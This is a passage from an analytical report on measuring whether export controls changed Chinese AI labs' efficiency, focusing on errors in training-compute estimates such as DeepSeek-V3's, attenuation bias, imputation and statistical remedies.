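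Searching for a break in the gap between the two groups removes worldwide changes only if they reach both groups at the same time. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first. If reasoning raised scores by 3 points at once and then increased growth from 8 to 15 points a year, a four-month delay would widen the gap by about 5 points before it began to close. An analyst could mistake this for a temporary effect of the October 2023 rule. Repeating the search on only the models without reasoning would help to distinguish the delay from an effect of the rule.

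A permutation test on randomly chosen groups of labs could show whether a break in the gap is unusual, but the search for a break date must be repeated for every group, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for every artificial series. Otherwise only the Chinese labs are tested at the date that gives them the largest break, and an ordinary fluctuation can look significant.

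## Errors in training-compute estimates

The tests described so far treat each model's training compute as known, but for most models it is an estimate that can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Such errors can hide a real break or create a false one. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, understating a lab's compute threefold has the same effect as adding 0.38 to the log-odds of its models' scores, which is more than DeepSeek's estimated effect of 0.28.

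### Two ways to estimate compute

The simplest method counts operations:

training compute = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

The other method starts from the hardware:

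training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed (the most operations it can do per second) that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, puts utilisation at around 30–50% for large runs. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because estimating compute from hardware usually involves guessing the utilisation.

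DeepSeek (2024) published enough about V3 to try both methods. In V3, a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters belong to separate "experts" and each token passes through only a few of them. *N* is therefore the 37 billion parameters active for any one token, not the full 671 billion. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million H800 chip-hours. Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, for which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives an H800's peak speed as about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

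| Method | Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Counting operations | All 671 billion parameters (wrong) | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | 8-bit peak speed, 23% utilisation | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 8-bit peak speed, 30–50% utilisation | 4.3–7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 16-bit peak speed, 30–50% utilisation | 2.8–4.7 × 10²⁴ |

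The first and third rows match exactly because the 23% utilisation was calculated by dividing the operation count by what the chips could have done at full speed, so the match doesn't independently confirm the estimate. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed typical utilisation would have overestimated V3's compute by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. But 23% is believable for this kind of model, because tokens have to travel between experts on different chips. As a separate check, the general cost formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for all stages of training.

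Epoch AI's table lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. The small difference from 3.3 × 10²⁴ may come from the later stages of training, which added 4.7% to the chip-hours.

### What the figure leaves out

The figure of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and experiments from its chip-hours, and these can use much more compute than the final run. The best evidence comes from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these disclosures with the estimated cost of each company's final runs:

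| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12% without its video models. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

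Leaving experiments out of compute estimates does not bias a break test if final runs always take the same share of a lab's research compute, because the omission changes the lab's log compute by a constant, which the developer effect absorbs. But a lab short of chips may cut experiments to protect its final run. If the final run stays the same size while its share rises from 10% to 20%, the lab's research compute has halved, but the compute figure in the regression would not change. If the lab's scores also hold steady, it has become twice as efficient in its use of research compute, and the regression would not detect this either.

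The figure also leaves out the compute that went into synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of one of its R1 reasoning models, but V3's chip-hours don't include those used to train the R1 model. If a lab distils a competitor's model, it is even harder for outsiders to work out how much compute to add.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from graded answers, can add compute after the main training run. Epoch AI estimated that the main reinforcement-learning phase in turning V3 into R1 took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, based partly on a guess at how many questions DeepSeek used at each step. DeepSeek later said that R1's training cost $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, this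 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours. At V3's utilisation, those hours give about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of Epoch's estimate. Adding these two figures to V3's compute gives totals for R1 of about 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a small difference on a logarithmic scale.

The gap could be much larger for newer models that rely more on reinforcement learning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, notes that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

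### How random errors flatten the slope

Let *x*\* be a model's true log compute and *x* = *x*\* + *u* the recorded value. Suppose the error *u* averages zero and is unrelated to *x*\* and to everything else that affects capability. The true relationship is

capability = *a* + *b*·*x*\* + error

Least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of *x* and capability, divided by the variance of *x*. Since *u* is unrelated to capability, the covariance is *b* × Var(*x*\*). But *u* does add to the variance of *x*, which becomes Var(*x*\*) + Var(*u*). In a large sample, therefore,

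estimated slope = *b* × Var(*x*\*) / [Var(*x*\*) + Var(*u*)]

Random errors in compute estimates multiply the slope by a fraction below one, making it too shallow. Statisticians call this attenuation. Collecting more models with equally poor estimates doesn't reduce it.

Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence label, which stands for a 90% range. If the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, dividing the half-width of the range by 1.645 gives their standard deviation. The table applies the formula assuming a true slope of 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, the estimate by Mertens and colleagues.

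| Label | 90% range | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Estimated slope if true compute has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude | Estimated slope if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× either way | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Likely | 10× either way | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Speculative | 31× either way | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

A standard deviation of one order of magnitude is close to the spread in the sample that Mertens and colleagues used. But developer and period effects limit the comparison to models from the same developer and period, which differ less in compute, so errors of the same size would cause more attenuation. Attenuation is less severe in comparisons within a model family, because the models usually share sources of error, such as a wrong token count.

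Attenuation also inflates compute multipliers. At a slope of 0.58, the 7.5-fold shared progress in that study would appear to be about 16-fold.

Even purely random errors can create a false intercept shift if average compute changes. When the slope is too shallow, the regression credits compute with too little of the later models' improvement and attributes the rest to the period:

false shift = (true slope − estimated slope) × rise in average log compute

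With slopes of 0.79 and 0.58, a tenfold rise in compute produces a false shift of 0.21 log-odds. Comparing Chinese labs with others removes this shift only if both groups' compute grew equally fast. Epoch found that compute grew 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. At those rates, Chinese labs would seem to lose about 0.09 log-odds relative to the others over two years.

The table probably overstates the problem, because some errors add noise to the regression without flattening the slope. When Epoch has few details about a model, it may fill the gaps with typical values, so the true figure is scattered around the estimate rather than the estimate around the true figure. This is called Berkson error. For a "Likely" estimate, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.48 log-odds (0.79 × 0.61), about as large as all the unexplained variation among major developers' models. Epoch's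 labels also describe the most uncertain of three figures (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a compute estimate may be more certain than its label indicates.

### Errors that change after a rule

Errors in training-compute estimates do little harm if they are the same for all of a lab's models, because the developer effect absorbs them, but they are much more serious if they change when an export control takes effect.

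Suppose a Chinese lab trains every model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but after a rule analysts record only 1 × 10²⁴. The models' scores haven't changed. For the lower compute figure, however, the regression line predicts log-odds that are lower by

0.79 × log₁₀(3) = 0.38

The models now score 0.38 above the prediction, which looks like an upward intercept shift. An analyst would conclude that the lab had become three times as efficient. A 2.3-fold understatement of compute is enough to produce a false shift as large as DeepSeek's effect, and errors of that size fall within Epoch's range for its best label.

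In general, the false compute multiplier equals the factor by which the error changed. A larger sample makes the false shift look more statistically significant. A comparison group helps only if its errors change by the same factor in the same direction. If compute estimates become too low by a factor of two for Chinese labs and too high by a factor of two for American labs, Chinese labs will seem to have become four times as efficient relative to American ones.

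These errors can arise even if every lab is honest. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of only 15–35% for main training runs on the H800 because the links between its chips are slow. Assuming 40% for a run that achieved 23% would overstate its compute by a factor of 1.7. If estimates contained this error only after Chinese labs switched to H800s, capability at a given level of estimated compute would falsely appear to fall by 0.19 log-odds.

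The spread of mixture-of-experts models can cause a larger error. In the nine-model example, the four Chinese models from before October 2023 use every parameter for every token, but the later group includes DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which don't. Counting all the parameters, as Mertens and colleagues appear to have done for V3, gives the right figures for the early models but makes V3's compute 18 times too high, so V3 looks worse by 1.0 log-odds. American labs use the design too. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

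Synthetic data can cause the opposite error. If labs use more of it after a rule takes effect, and estimates omit the compute used to generate it, their later models will look more efficient than they are. Because the errors go in both directions, it is hard to tell even the sign of the overall bias.

### Have labs become more secretive?

Chinese companies have good reasons to hide their hardware, especially if they use smuggled chips. Pilz and colleagues report that announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to US sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s. In 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Secrecy therefore seems to have grown before the October 2022 rule, although the controls may have increased it further.

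The effect on the available data is less clear. Pilz and colleagues compared the Chinese systems in their dataset with the market research firm IDC's estimate of China's total computing power. The dataset's share of that total was 14% in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, so coverage did not collapse after the controls. But this comparison doesn't account for chips missing from both sources. The dataset also identifies only about 2,000 A800s and H800s, out of at least 200,000 that Chinese companies bought.

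Secrecy about chips matters less for open-weight models, because analysts can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens without knowing the hardware. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3 and check its parameter count. The token count is harder to verify, but to understate V3's compute threefold, DeepSeek would have had to hide about 30 trillion training tokens and also misreport its chip-hours. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and, if anything, considered the reported chip-hours high for this design. TechSpot reports that DeepSeek first acknowledged owning A100s in a filing about R1. It used them for early experiments with smaller models, and V3's compute figure excludes such experiments.

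The evidence that Western labs disclose less is stronger. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed the criteria and the list of companies. Training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 late.

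DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged only 30 in the index, so companies that publish their models' weights may still withhold much other information. But a break test depends most on parameter and token counts, which Chinese labs often publish. Data quality may therefore have changed more for American models than for Chinese ones after 2023, which an analyst concerned only with hidden Chinese chips could miss.

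### Missing and imputed figures

Epoch AI's table has no training-compute estimates for many leading American models released since 2024, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are labelled "Likely", and GPT-5's is labelled "Speculative". Most leading Chinese open-weight models from 2025 have estimates labelled "Confident" or "Likely". The main reason for the difference seems to be openness rather than nationality, since Alibaba's closed Qwen2.5-Max has no estimate either.

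Missing compute figures reduce the sample but don't necessarily bias it. If labs withheld compute only for their largest runs, the remaining models could still show the correct relationship, provided it is a straight line. The problem is worse if American labs hide the compute of unusually efficient models to protect their methods, because the American models left in the sample would then be less efficient than average. If Chinese labs also preferred to publicise impressively low compute figures, Chinese models would seem more efficient than they are. A change in either habit after an export rule would create a false shift in the estimated relationship.

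When a model's training compute is unknown, analysts sometimes estimate it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to compute for models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. It repeats this across many benchmarks.

Inferring a model's training compute from its score makes a break test circular. Suppose a lab becomes three times as efficient and its next model's score rises by 0.38 log-odds. An analyst using this method would infer that the lab used three times as much compute, which puts the model back on the old curve and hides the efficiency gain. If half of the models released after a rule had imputed compute and the rest had correct figures, the analyst would find a shift of only about 0.19 instead of 0.38. The imputed models would also lie too close to the line, making the estimate look more precise than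 it is.

Imputing training compute only for American models could create a false break between countries. If labs in both countries became more efficient, the improvement would show up in the regression for Chinese models with real compute figures but not for American models with imputed ones. Chinese labs would then appear to have gained on American labs.

Epoch AI's study of compute trends used 11 imputed compute figures, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was more defensible than using them to relate compute to benchmark scores, because the study examined compute over time. In its guide, Epoch advises excluding such estimates from analyses of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

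### Remedies and their limits

The easiest way to deal with these errors is to drop the weakest estimates. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from LifeArchitect, a website that publishes guesses about closed models. The results were broadly the same for the remaining 793 models. The excluded figures look unreliable. For example, LifeArchitect's figure for GPT-4.5 works out at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate.

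Dropping uncertain estimates removes only the errors that the analyst already suspects. Without GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model in the last period was DeepSeek-V3, whose compute figure was 18 times too high. Dropping them also removes many of the best closed American models, weakening the comparison group.

Another approach is to calculate bounds. Suppose ten Chinese models released after a rule all have "Confident" estimates. If all ten estimates were too high, or all too low, by a factor of three, the estimated shift would be off by 0.38 log-odds. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the 90% range would be only about ±0.12. For American models with "Likely" estimates, the worst case is 0.79. Together, the two worst cases give a bound of 1.17 log-odds, equivalent to a 30-fold difference in efficiency, which is too wide to be useful.

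Analysts can often learn more by working out how large an error would explain a result. For example, an apparent fourfold gain in efficiency disappears if the analyst understated later compute by a factor of four relative to earlier compute. An error that large is unlikely for a group of open-weight models with published parameter and token counts, but quite possible for closed models.

Simulation-extrapolation, which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994, can correct for attenuation. The analyst adds more random error to the compute figures, measures how much the slope falls, and extrapolates back to zero error. Suppose the true slope is 0.79, the compute estimates are rated "Likely", and true compute has a spread of one order of magnitude. The uncorrected slope is then 0.58. Doubling the variance of the errors lowers the slope to 0.45, and tripling the variance lowers it to 0.37. A quadratic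 curve through these three points gives about 0.74 at zero error, which recovers most of the loss.

The method requires a good estimate of the size of the errors, and Epoch's labels provide only a rough one. It would overcorrect for Berkson errors, which don't flatten the slope. It also can't detect whether Chinese figures became too low after an export-control rule, because the noise it adds averages zero.

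A second measure of compute can help even if it is noisy too. Let *z* be the log of a lab's chip purchases. If its errors are unrelated to those in *x*, then

*b* = Cov(*z*, capability) / Cov(*z*, *x*)

Errors in *x* no longer matter, because they don't affect either covariance. This is an instrumental-variable estimate.

Chip purchases are unlikely to meet the conditions for a second measure of training compute. A lab with more chips can run more experiments as well as larger final runs, so purchases affect capability in ways that a model's training compute doesn't capture. Purchase records describe companies, while the regression needs figures for individual models. They also leave out smuggled chips, which became more important because of the controls, so the errors in the second measure change after a rule too. The data also have large gaps. According to public reports, the Chinese company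 ByteDance has about 310,000 chips from the H100's generation, but Pilz and colleagues could place only 8,000 of them in known supercomputers.

Hardware records may be more useful for checking individual figures. Pilz and colleagues matched about half of the 25 largest known training runs, and about two thirds of the Chinese runs they checked, to supercomputers that could plausibly have handled them. A claimed training run would deserve a closer look if it required far more chips than its developer could have had.

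Better disclosure would help more than any statistical correction. The European Union's guidelines for AI developers allow either estimation method but require accuracy within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Understating compute by a factor of 1.3 would create a false shift of only 0.09 log-odds. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the guidelines also count compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, so mixing the new figures with older ones that leave it out would add another error that changes over time.

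Researchers would also need access to the compute figures, which developers report to the European Commission. Developers must notify the Commission only about models that reach 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times DeepSeek-V3's training compute, so the requirement would miss many of the Chinese models that a break test needs.
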